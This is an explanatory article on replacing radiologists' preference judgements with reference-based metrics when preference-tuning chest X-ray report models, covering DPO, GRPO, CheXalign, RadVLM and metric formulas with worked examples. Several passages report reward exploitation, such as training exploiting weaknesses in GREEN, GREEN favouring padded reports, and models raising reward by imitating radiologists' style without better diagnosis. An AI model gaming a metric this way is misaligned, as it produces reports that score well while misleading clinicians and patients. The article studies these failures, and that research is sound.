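# Reference-based automatic metrics as substitutes for expert feedback in preference tuning

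## Expert feedback, reference texts and preference tuning

Preference tuning trains a language model to produce outputs that people judge better than the alternatives. Developers apply it late, after the model has learned language in general and been trained on worked examples of the task. In the standard form, a person compares two outputs for the same input and marks the better one, and training then makes outputs like it more likely. Most careful readers can do this for a general-purpose assistant, but a model that drafts chest X-ray reports needs a radiologist, because two reports can be equally fluent and only someone who can interpret the image can tell which is right.

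Preference tuning needs many such comparisons, and radiologists' time is expensive. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports using 66,000 pairs of answers, judged by another language model, to train one component of its reasoning model to recognise helpful answers. If a radiologist spent two minutes on each pair (an assumed figure, probably low for an image and two reports), 66,000 pairs would take 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work. *CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls the cost of collecting radiologists' preferences at scale prohibitive. Some places also have very few radiologists. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) notes that Rwanda had 11 for 12 million people in 2015.

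Hospitals do, however, have large archives of X-rays paired with the reports radiologists wrote about them in routine work. Such a report can serve as a *reference*, a text treated as the correct answer for one image. A *reference-based metric* computes a score from the reference and a *candidate*, the text a model generates for the same image. Computing the score requires neither the image nor a person. Hein and colleagues trained report-writing models on these scores instead of radiologists' choices. Whether this substitution is sound depends on how the training procedure uses the scores.

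### Imitation, and what it leaves out

A developer with an archive of reports will normally begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce reference texts word by word. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, write the loss, the quantity that training reduces, for an image-to-report model as

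$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(a_i \mid v, q, a_{<i})$$

Here $v$ is the image, $q$ is the instruction, and $a_1, \ldots, a_L$ are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the reference report. $p(a_i \mid v, q, a_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to the $i$-th token, given the image, the instruction and the reference tokens before it. The loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to the radiologist's words.

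This works well for learning the vocabulary and layout of a report. But the loss is a sum over tokens and doesn't assess the report as a whole. The word "no" before "pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall) decides the diagnosis, while the choice between "seen" and "identified" is a matter of taste, but each is one token and the loss gives neither extra weight. Gundersen and colleagues describe the objective as agnostic to clinical utility for this reason.

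SFT also shows the model texts to imitate but none to avoid. Hein and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on good answers also raised the probability of bad answers to the same prompts. This can happen because a wrong report shares most of its words with a right one. Preference tuning adds texts to avoid, since each comparison contains an output whose probability should go down.

Developers of general assistants also moved from demonstrations to comparisons because people often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer themselves, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization*. In radiology, however, expert demonstrations already exist as a by-product of care, while a developer would have to pay for comparisons.

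### Reward models and the KL penalty

The older route from comparisons to a trained model goes through a *reward model*, a network trained on human preferences to predict which output people would favour. Its raw material is the *preference pair*: two candidates for one input $x$, one marked chosen ($y^+$) and the other rejected ($y^-$). The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that each output has a hidden quality $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

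$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two outputs of equal quality each have a probability of one half of being preferred, and an output whose quality is higher by 2 has a probability of about 88 per cent. Developers often build the reward model from a copy of the SFT model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train it to score chosen outputs above rejected ones.

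Reinforcement learning then adjusts the *policy*, which is the model in training seen as a probability distribution over outputs. The aim is a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable weights $\theta$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs $x$ and the outputs $y$ that the policy generates for them, and $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, usually the SFT model. (Most papers write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and call it the "reference model", a term unrelated to reference reports.) The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this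 divergence is penalized.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this KL penalty. It keeps the policy near outputs resembling those the reward model was fitted to, because the reward model is accurate only on those. It also preserves variety, since the policy might otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. If the reward ranks outputs wrongly, the penalty limits how far training follows it but does not correct it. The strength of the penalty varies considerably in practice. Gundersen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01, while DeepSeek-AI used 0.001 and also replaced the frozen copy with the current policy every 400 steps, which lets the policy drift further.

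Nothing in the objective requires $r$ to come from people. Any procedure that turns an output into a number can take its place.

### DPO and GRPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the policy that maximises the penalised reward is proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the input. Both candidates in a pair share the input, so the extra term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy and its frozen copy:

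$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them, and the other symbols are as before. Each fraction is the factor by which an output's probability has changed since training began. At the first step both fractions equal 1, so every pair contributes $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen output becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the KL penalty is still present through $\pi_0$.

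This loss uses the order of the two candidates but not their scores, so when a metric chooses between them, a pair with nearly equal scores trains the policy in the same way as a pair with very different scores. The loss also updates the policy most strongly on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the opposite order to the label. This is sensible when the label is right, but when a metric has marked the worse report as chosen, the loss corrects the policy more strongly for favouring the better one.

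Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the numerical scores. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it for mathematical reasoning as a cheaper form of reinforcement learning. Earlier methods trained a second network to estimate how much reward to expect on each input. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ candidates for one input, scores them all, and uses the group itself as the standard of comparison. The *advantage* of the $i$-th candidate is

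$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the score of that candidate and std is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training raises the probability of candidates with a positive advantage and lowers that of candidates with a negative one, within a cap on the size of each update and subject to the KL penalty. Every token in a candidate receives the same advantage. If a report has five correct sentences and one false one, all six get the same push.

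If four candidate reports score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the mean is 0.4, the standard deviation is about 0.14, and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41 give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small differences, whether they reflect a clinical error or a choice of adjective. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator, which prevents division by zero when all candidates tie but changes little otherwise.

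DPO and GRPO also differ in where their candidates come from. Basic DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs sampled from the starting model before training. GRPO samples new candidates from the policy as it changes, so its metric must score texts that nobody had seen when the metric was designed.

DPO and GRPO both compare candidates only with other candidates for the same input. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards lead to the same preferences and the same best policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the input, and GRPO removes such an amount directly by subtracting the group mean. A metric therefore harms training if it ranks two reports on the same X-ray in the wrong order, but not if it scores every report on a difficult X-ray too low by the same amount.

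### Four sources of preference

These methods can get their scores or choices from four sources, which differ in the evidence they use and the expert time they require.

| Source of the signal | What it checks the candidate against | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | The image and the clinical context | Every comparison |
| Learned reward model | The input, by way of patterns in past preferences | A large set of comparisons before training |
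| Reference-free grader | The input directly | None per comparison |
| Reference-based metric | A text an expert wrote about the same input | None beyond the text on file |

A method in one category can supply training data for another. DeepSeek-AI used a grader without references to produce 66,000 pairs for training a reward model. A language model compared each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. For mathematics, the same project used no reward model and instead compared the model's final answer with the known correct one, which is the simplest kind of reference-based metric. A rule can recognise the one right answer to a sum, but a radiologist can correctly describe the same X-ray in many ways, so a metric for reports has to distinguish harmless differences in wording from harmful factual ones.

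A reference-free grader would check a radiology report against the X-ray, as a radiologist does. To do this, it would have to read X-rays reliably, which is most of what the report-writing model is being trained to do. Hein and colleagues use references because they consider a good grader of this kind difficult to obtain.

A procedure that handles only text can score a report on an image it never receives, because the reference stands in for the image by recording what a radiologist saw in it. Suppose the reference reads "small right pleural effusion, no pneumothorax" (an effusion is fluid around the lung). If one candidate mentions a little fluid on the right side and another calls the lungs and pleural spaces clear, the procedure can score the first higher by comparing the texts alone. However, treating a difference from the reference as an error about the image is an inference, and it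 is reliable only to the extent that the radiologist's report is correct and complete.

### The report and the archives

Chest X-ray reports have a fairly stable structure, although radiologists do not label the sections consistently. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes as many as eleven sections, of which three matter most here. The *clinical indication*, listed there as history or clinical history, gives the reason for the examination and often the patient's symptoms. The *findings* describe in detail what the radiologist observed, and the *impression* summarises and interprets those observations. Other sections name the earlier studies used for comparison or describe how the images were taken. Hein and colleagues and Gundersen and colleagues both train models to write the findings, so they use the findings section as the reference.

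Both groups train on MIMIC-CXR, an archive that Johnson and colleagues assembled at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It contains 377,110 images from 227,835 studies of 65,379 patients. Each study is one examination, with its images and a single report. The team identified patients who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, then collected all chest X-rays those patients had at the hospital in that period. Radiologists dictated the reports while reading the images, as part of routine care.

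CheXpert Plus, from a group at Stanford University, adds reports to an older collection of X-rays. It pairs 223,228 images with 187,711 reports on 64,725 patients. Nearly all the reports (187,575) have an impression, but only about a quarter (47,328) have a separate findings section, which limits how many a developer can use if they want findings as references.

Together the two archives hold more than 415,000 reports, which explains their appeal as a substitute for new expert labour. But the radiologists wrote for the doctors treating the patient, and they had more information than a model usually receives. Johnson and colleagues note that the radiologists could see the reason for the examination and the patient's earlier images. A report also covers every image in its study, commonly a frontal and a side view, whereas the model of Gundersen and colleagues receives only one frontal image.

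Whether a score computed against such reports can replace the radiologist in training depends on two empirical questions. The first is whether the score ranks several candidates for the same X-ray as an expert would. The second is whether it still does so when the candidates come from a policy that hundreds of updates have trained to raise the score.

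## How metric scores become a training signal

Developers can use metric scores offline, to select the preference pairs for DPO before training begins, or online, to supply the rewards for GRPO throughout training. Hein and colleagues' CheXalign pipeline is a well-documented example of the offline route. The best comparison for the online route is RadVLM, Gundersen and colleagues' report-writing model.

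### From four candidates to one pair

Hein and colleagues started from CheXagent, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had already undergone SFT on chest X-ray tasks. They drew 80,000 examples from the MIMIC-CXR training set and had CheXagent write four reports for each. The model sampled each word in proportion to its assigned probability, so the four reports usually differed. A metric then scored each one against the single report on file. They used the highest-scoring report as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, and discarded the other two.

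They did this with two very different metrics. GREEN is a language-model grader that counts the findings a candidate shares with the reference and the candidate's clinically significant errors. BERTScore measures how similar the words of two texts are in context. It was developed for general language processing, and the version used here was not trained on medical text.

An example yielded no pair when all four reports had the same score. This removed 1,246 examples (1.6 per cent) under GREEN and only 31 (0.04 per cent) under BERTScore. The difference probably reflects how the scores are calculated. GREEN depends on small counts, so two different reports can easily get the same score, whereas BERTScore averages many continuous similarities and almost never ties unless the texts are nearly identical. A low rate of ties therefore does not show that a metric detects more clinical differences.

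The chosen reports had an average GREEN score of 0.63 and the rejected ones 0.26. For BERTScore the averages were 0.90 and 0.85. Hein and colleagues also compared both sets of reports with the references using CheXbert, a program that extracts 14 labels, such as pneumothorax, fracture and support devices, from a report. For pairs selected with GREEN, agreement pooled over all 14 labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.67 for the chosen reports and 0.51 for the rejected ones. For pairs selected with BERTScore, it was 0.68 and 0.49. BERTScore, which has no medical training, therefore separated good reports from bad ones about as well as GREEN, at least on these labels.

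The two metrics do not always select the same reports. For one X-ray that Hein and colleagues use as an example, the reference report mentions partial collapse at the base of both lungs. Of the four candidates, the one that described well-expanded lungs and a possible trace of fluid on the left had the highest GREEN score (0.67) and the lowest BERTScore (0.85). Training therefore makes this report more likely with the GREEN pair and less likely with the BERTScore pair. For another patient, who had a breathing tube, both metrics ranked the same report highest and the same one lowest.

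Keeping only the highest- and lowest-scoring of four reports widens the score gap, so the label is more likely to be right than for two reports taken at random. But it also favours reports with inflated scores. If four reports are equally good and their scores differ only through noise in the metric, the rule still produces a pair, and DPO trains on it like any other pair.

### DPO and four variants

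Training then made one pass over the pairs, updating the language part of the model but not the part that processes images. Besides DPO, Hein and colleagues tried four related methods on CheXagent.

Length-controlled DPO (LC-DPO) adds a term for the difference in length between the two reports, so a pair has less influence when the chosen report is also the longer one. DPO's loss keeps falling as training increases the model's preference for the chosen report over the rejected one. Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces it with a squared loss that rises again once that preference has increased by more than a set amount, which should limit overfitting.

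Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) treats each report individually as desirable or undesirable instead of comparing pairs, so each pair supplies two training examples. It compares the change in a report's probability with the policy's average drift from its frozen copy. Odds-ratio preference optimization (ORPO) keeps the SFT loss on the chosen report and adds a penalty that grows as the rejected report becomes more probable relative to the chosen one. It needs no frozen copy, so it has no KL penalty. ORPO took about 0.7 times as long to train as DPO, and KTO took 2.2 times as long.

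Each method has its own settings, such as $\beta$ in DPO. Hein and colleagues chose them using a length-corrected version of GREEN, because plain GREEN gave higher scores to padded reports.

### Results of the offline route

The main results are CheXbert F1 scores on the MIMIC-CXR test set. F1 is high only when a model mentions most of the findings in the reference and adds few others. The table shows the average of four F1 scores. Micro F1, which pools the labels, and macro F1, which gives each label equal weight, are each calculated over all 14 labels and over five common ones.

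| Model and training | GREEN pairs | BERTScore pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CheXagent before preference tuning | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| with DPO | 51.4 | 53.7 |
| with LC-DPO | 48.1 | 53.0 |
| with IPO | 49.3 | 53.8 |
| with KTO | 51.7 | 54.6 |
| with ORPO | 51.5 | 53.1 |
| CheXagent-2 before preference tuning | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| with DPO | 56.4 | 55.0 |

For CheXagent, every method scored higher with BERTScore pairs than any method did with GREEN pairs. Hein and colleagues had not expected this and suggest that training exploited weaknesses in GREEN more than in BERTScore. The pattern holds across five methods, which makes it more convincing than any single comparison in the table. Differences between the methods are less certain, because each result comes from a single training run and the published confidence intervals reflect only the choice of test cases. The gap between 53.7 for DPO and 53.8 for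 IPO is meaningless, and even KTO's lead might disappear if training were repeated.

Scores also improved on metrics that were not used to select the pairs. KTO with BERTScore pairs raised the GREEN score from 0.249 to 0.304, compared with 0.328 with GREEN pairs. On a small test set of 208 CheXpert Plus reports, which was not used in preference tuning, the GREEN score rose from 0.248 to 0.308 with BERTScore pairs and to 0.341 with GREEN pairs.

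CheXagent-2 gained much less. It is a smaller but stronger model, with 3 billion parameters, and it receives the clinical indication along with the image. Hein and colleagues trained it on the full set of about 148,000 examples, but only one of the four component scores changed significantly. That score, pooled over 14 labels, rose from 57.8 to 59.7 with either metric. With BERTScore pairs, the F1 score for pneumonia fell from 28.4 to 6.6, while scores for common labels such as an enlarged heart and support devices improved. With GREEN pairs, the pneumonia score rose to 32.5. Scores for single labels are noisy, but this example shows that a pooled average can rise while performance on a serious finding falls.

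A better starting model has less to gain from preference tuning, which may explain most of the contrast between the two models. They also generated their test reports differently, with CheXagent sampling words at random in proportion to their probability and CheXagent-2 always taking the most probable word. Preference tuning makes a model's worse outputs less likely, and this helps most when the final report is sampled at random. Part of CheXagent's gain could therefore come from drawing fewer bad reports, which a developer could also achieve without preference data by changing the sampling method. Running both models with the same sampling method would separate the two explanations.

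Hein and colleagues also checked whether training on reports had damaged other skills, using six tasks that included identifying diseases and answering questions about an image. CheXagent's average accuracy was 76.0 per cent before training and 75.4 to 76.2 per cent after, depending on the method. CheXagent-2's average stayed at 82.2 per cent, but with GREEN pairs its accuracy fell from 83.2 to 80.5 per cent on question answering and rose on four of the other tasks.

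The study's only expert judgement came from one radiologist, who read six reports on each of three X-rays and marked the correct and incorrect statements. On one X-ray, CheXagent-2 had missed fluid around both lungs and called most of the lungs clear, but it reported the fluid after training with either metric. On the other two, the versions trained with BERTScore pairs made errors, while the radiologist found no outright errors in the versions trained with GREEN pairs. This reverses the CheXbert ranking for CheXagent. Three hand-picked cases are too few to show which ranking is right, and Hein and colleagues regard the study as incomplete without a larger evaluation by radiologists. CheXalign shows that training with an automatic metric can raise scores on other metrics, but it leaves open whether radiologists would prefer the resulting reports.

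### Pairs that contain the reference itself

In CheXalign, the model writes both reports in a pair. A developer could instead use the radiologist's report as the chosen text, but then the difficulty is finding a good text to reject.

*RRG-DPO*, by Liu, Wei and colleagues, takes its rejected texts from existing training reports. For each reference, it retrieves the 20 training reports with the most similar text and selects the one whose CheXbert labels conflict with the reference most. The model does not have to write any candidates, and preparing all the data took about 4.6 hours. In comparisons on one model, EKAGen, CheXbert F1 was 0.380 before preference tuning. Tuning with a random report as the rejected text lowered it to 0.359, while using a similar report raised it to 0.407 and using a similar report selected for conflicting labels raised it to 0.420. Liu and colleagues suspect that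 a random report is too easy to distinguish from the reference to teach the model anything useful.

They then refined the loss. Because a rejected report usually contains many sentences that are true of the image, they deleted the conflicting sentences and added a penalty if the remaining text became less probable. With this and a similar safeguard for the chosen report, F1 rose to 0.443. However, CheXbert both selected the rejected texts and produced this score. RadGraph F1, which measures overlap in clinical entities and the relations between them, rose only from 0.201 to 0.207.

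Another drawback of using the reference as the chosen text is that a radiologist's report differs from a model's in style as well as content, and DPO has no way to separate the two differences. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to remove the difference in style. Software extracts the medical entities from both reports, notes whether each is present or absent, and lists the mismatches. GPT-4o then rewrites the model's report so that its facts match the reference while its wording stays close to the original. The rewritten report becomes the chosen text, and the model's original becomes the rejected one.

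CheXalign avoids most of the difference in style between the chosen and rejected reports with less work, since one model writes both. But the chosen report can be no better than the best of that model's four attempts. If all four omit a fracture, the chosen report does too, and DPO makes that report more likely.

### The metric as a live reward

Gundersen and colleagues built RadVLM by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL, a general 8-billion-parameter model for images and text, on more than a million chest X-ray examples. They then trained it with GRPO, using a reward based on RadCliQ. RadCliQ is a weighted combination of several metrics, including BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and a comparison of CheXbert labels, with weights fitted to the number of errors radiologists found in reports. Lower RadCliQ scores are better, so the reward is the score with its sign reversed.

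At each training step, the model wrote eight candidate reports for each of 512 X-rays. RadCliQ scored all 4,096 reports, and GRPO compared each one with the other seven for the same image. The training objective gave no further benefit for raising a token's probability by more than 28 per cent or lowering it by more than 20 per cent relative to the policy that had written the reports. Over 300 steps, RadCliQ scored about 1.2 million reports. At two minutes per report, a radiologist would need about 41,000 hours to score them all. RadCliQ was still slow enough that Gundersen and colleagues ran 32 copies of it in parallel.

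They applied the same procedure to the original Qwen3-VL, which had not been fine-tuned on chest X-rays. The table gives both models' scores before and after GRPO.

| Metric | Part of the reward? | RadVLM | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadCliQ (lower is better) | The reward itself | 1.14 → 0.86 | 1.67 → 1.05 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 53.3 → 59.2 | 42.0 → 55.8 |
| RadGraph F1 | Yes | 19.0 → 25.8 | 10.8 → 22.5 |
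| CheXbert F1, micro | In a related form | 49.0 → 57.0 | 35.3 → 47.4 |
| CheXbert F1, macro | In a related form | 30.5 → 33.4 | 20.4 → 22.3 |
| ROUGE-L (shared word sequences) | No | 26.0 → 29.9 | 14.0 → 24.7 |
| GREEN | No | 29.1 → 32.7 | 21.9 → 25.8 |

RadVLM improved on every measure, but most of these measures contribute to the reward in some form. The strongest evidence of improvement is the 12 per cent rise in GREEN, which had no role in training and which Gundersen and colleagues treat as the independent check. RadGraph F1, a component of the reward, rose by 36 per cent. The macro CheXbert score, in which rare findings count as much as common ones, rose less than the micro score.

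After GRPO alone, Qwen3-VL, a general model, scored better on RadCliQ, BERTScore and RadGraph F1 than the fine-tuned RadVLM had before GRPO. It scored worse on GREEN (25.8 against 29.1) and much worse on macro CheXbert F1 (22.3 against 30.5). One reading is that a model can earn much of this reward by learning how radiologists usually write, without becoming equally good at recognising disease. If so, metric rewards work best as an addition to SFT, which is how Gundersen and colleagues recommend using them.

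Another version of RadVLM was trained to write out its reasoning before the report. It scored almost the same, with a RadCliQ of 0.87, but used more compute per report.

### Near-ties and the size of the push

Because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores in a group, a trivial difference can even get more weight than a large one. Four candidate reports that score 0.25, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75 get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Now suppose that the four reports on another X-ray score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. The mean is 0.5025, the standard deviation is about 0.0043, and the last report gets an advantage of

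$$\frac{0.51 - 0.5025}{0.0043} \approx 1.73$$

while the others get −0.58 each. A lead of 0.01 over three tied reports thus produces a stronger push than a lead of 0.25 over the nearest rival did on the first X-ray. (Some software calculates the standard deviation with a slightly different divisor. The two advantages are then 1.22 and 1.50, and the order is the same.) With eight candidates, as in RadVLM, a report that is alone ahead of seven tied ones gets an advantage of 2.65, however small its lead.

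If an X-ray is normal and all eight candidates correctly describe it as normal, they differ only in wording. A continuous metric like RadCliQ will still give them slightly different scores, and the rescaling magnifies these differences. Some of this noise averages out over thousands of X-rays, but a consistent bias in the metric toward a stock phrase or a particular length does not, because it pushes the policy in the same direction every time.

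Since both routes compare only candidates for the same image, a report with a low score can still be chosen. In the CheXalign illustrations, the chosen report for the patient with the breathing tube had a GREEN score of 0.38, lower than the 0.50 for the rejected report for the patient with partial lung collapse. Training made the 0.38 report more likely and the 0.50 report less likely. This was correct because the harder image produces lower scores overall. A metric could separate easy X-rays from hard ones perfectly and still be useless for training if it couldn't rank reports for the same image.

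### From the first metric rewards to 2026

Researchers were rewarding report-writing models for agreement with a reference before DPO or GRPO existed. *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation* (Miura, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) rewarded a model for mentioning the same clinical entities as the reference and for describing them consistently with it, and combined this with BERTScore. *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2022) based the reward on RadGraph, which was trained on expert annotations of chest X-ray reports and also captures how entities are related. Both papers used reinforcement learning that compares a sampled report's score with the score of the report the model would write by default for the same image. GRPO's comparison with the group average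 developed from that idea.

Hein and colleagues introduced the offline approach to this line of work in 2024 and published the final version of their paper at a computational linguistics conference in July 2025. Researchers began using GRPO for report writing that same year. Before RadVLM, the closest system was DeepMedix-R1. According to Gundersen and colleagues, it combined rewards for similar wording and used no explicit clinical measure.

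Work from 2026 tends to combine several rewards. *RadAgent* (Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO, with eight attempts per scan, to train a system that writes chest CT reports by calling a series of specialised tools. The reward for the report adds two scores: agreement with the reference on 18 disease labels, and a language model's count of matching abnormal findings, with half credit for a finding that is right except for a detail such as its location. Other terms reward sensible use of the tools. The system's macro F1 score on the 18 labels was 5.8 points higher than that of CT-Chat, the model that supplies its first draft. But metric-based training accounts for only part of this gain, because an untrained version of the system already beat CT-Chat on the same score. That part is also less certain, because the same program extracts the labels for both the reward and the evaluation.

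Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation*, because they compare the same model before and after the reward stage and include a metric that was not a reward. Their model, ARIVE, inspects regions of a chest X-ray one at a time before writing the report. After SFT, they optimised it with four rewards: one for locating the right regions, two for agreement on CheXbert labels (in the reasoning and in the final report) and one for RadGraph agreement. They gave rare labels extra weight. On MIMIC-CXR, macro CheXbert F1 rose from 0.410 to 0.437 and RadGraph F1 from 0.236 to 0.271. GREEN, the metric not used as a reward, rose from 0.320 to 0.360.

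The rewards partly conflict. When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for CheXbert agreement in the final report, pooled CheXbert F1 on a set of abnormal X-rays fell from 0.545 to 0.526, while RadGraph F1 rose slightly, from 0.207 to 0.212. A developer who combines metrics therefore has to decide on other grounds how much each should count.

Huang and colleagues also had a radiologist grade reports on 100 X-rays from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. The radiologists' original reports averaged 3.88, ARIVE's 3.47, and those of Qwen3.5, a much larger general-purpose model, 3.51. ARIVE had clearly beaten Qwen3.5 on all seven clinical metrics, two of which had served as rewards, with a RadGraph F1 of 0.271 against 0.200, but the difference between their average grades was negligible. Only one radiologist did the grading, and it did not include reports from ARIVE before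 the reward stage, so it cannot show whether the rewards improved the reports in a radiologist's judgment.

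## What the metrics measure and what they overlook

Reference-based metrics measure how closely two reports agree, and the common ones fall into four families. The first counts shared words, the second compares numerical representations of words, the third compares clinical facts extracted from both reports, and the fourth estimates or counts the errors a radiologist would find. *ReXrank* (2024), a public leaderboard for report-writing models, publishes scores from all four.

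The families can disagree sharply about the same text. Suppose the reference for an X-ray reads "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size normal." A model writes two candidates:

- Candidate A: "No pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size normal."
- Candidate B: "There is a little fluid at the left lung base. The heart is not enlarged. Pneumothorax is absent."

A misses the only abnormality. B reports it in plain words and gets the rest right, so a metric that labels preference pairs should mark B as chosen. The BLEU and ROUGE-L scores below are exact calculations. The other metrics depend on trained models, and the discussion of their scores for A and B is based on the metrics' definitions rather than on running the software.

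### Word overlap: BLEU and ROUGE-L

BLEU comes from machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words, and measures how many of the candidate's n-grams also occur in the reference. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, give the formula as

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ \exp(1 - r/c) & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

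Here $p_n$ is the fraction of the candidate's n-grams that match the reference, and $c$ and $r$ are the lengths of the candidate and the reference. The weights $w_n$ are normally equal, so the exponential is the geometric mean of the fractions. The brevity penalty, BP, prevents a candidate from scoring high with only a few words that are likely to match. The standard version uses sequences of up to four words ($N = 4$), but radiology papers often use BLEU-2, which stops at pairs.

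A has eight words, and seven of them match. (The word "no" occurs twice in A but only once in the reference, and BLEU credits a repeated word only as often as the reference contains it.) Six of A's seven word pairs match, as do five of its six triples and four of its five sequences of four. Ignoring capitals and full stops, the score is

$$\text{BLEU}(A) = e^{\,1 - 9/8} \times \left(\tfrac{7}{8} \cdot \tfrac{6}{7} \cdot \tfrac{5}{6} \cdot \tfrac{4}{5}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.88 \times 0.84 \approx 0.74$$

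B shares three of its 18 words with the reference ("left", "heart" and "pneumothorax") and none of its word pairs. One zero makes the geometric mean zero, so B scores 0. Chang and colleagues apply smoothing to avoid such zeros. A common smoothing method, adding one to every count, raises B's score to about 0.08 and A's to 0.76.

The penalty has little to do with how serious the error is. Changing "small" to "large" in the reference's own text misstates the severity, while changing it to "tiny" is harmless, yet both changes give a score of 0.86. Changing "left" to "right" gives 0.75, which is lower only because "left" is the second word of the text and belongs to more n-grams than "small", the first. In *FineRadScore*, Huang, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) give a starker example, in which "there is a focal lesion" scores highly against "there is no focal lesion" on BLEU-1, which uses single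 words. The score is 0.8 because four of the five words match and the lengths are equal.

BLEU can also accept several references for one input and count an n-gram as a match if it occurs in any of them. A second reference report worded like B would therefore raise B's score considerably, but archives such as MIMIC-CXR hold one report per study.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has $L$ words, precision is $L/c$, recall is $L/r$, and their usual combination is

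$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{c + r}$$

For A, $L$ is 7 and the score is 14/17, or 0.82. For B, $L$ is only 2, because B mentions the heart before the pneumothorax and the reference does the opposite. Its score is 4/27, or 0.15. A radiologist wouldn't care about the order of those two sentences.

### Embedding similarity: BERTScore

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model converts each word (or piece of a word) into an embedding, a long list of numbers that depends on both the word and its context. Words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. If $u_1, \ldots, u_c$ are the embeddings for the candidate and $v_1, \ldots, v_r$ those for the reference, then

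$$P = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \max_{j}\, \cos(u_i, v_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} \max_{i}\, \cos(u_i, v_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. $P$ averages the best match for each candidate word, $R$ does the same for each reference word, and $F$ is the score most papers use.

This should help B, because "fluid" can match "effusion", "little" can match "small", and "absent" can get partial credit for matching "no". The review *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* gives a similar example, in which "no pneumothorax seen" and "no evidence of collapsed lung" could score high despite sharing few words. It also warns that BERTScore does not measure factual accuracy and may give high scores to plausible but wrong statements.

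A shows why. Seven of its words have exact counterparts in similar contexts, and its extra "no" can match the "no" before "pneumothorax", since BERTScore allows two words to share a counterpart. Only "small" and "left" in the reference lack a close match. A would very probably still score above B, though by a smaller margin than under BLEU. Putting "no" before "effusion" does change that word's embedding, but only modestly, and the word contributes just one term to an average.

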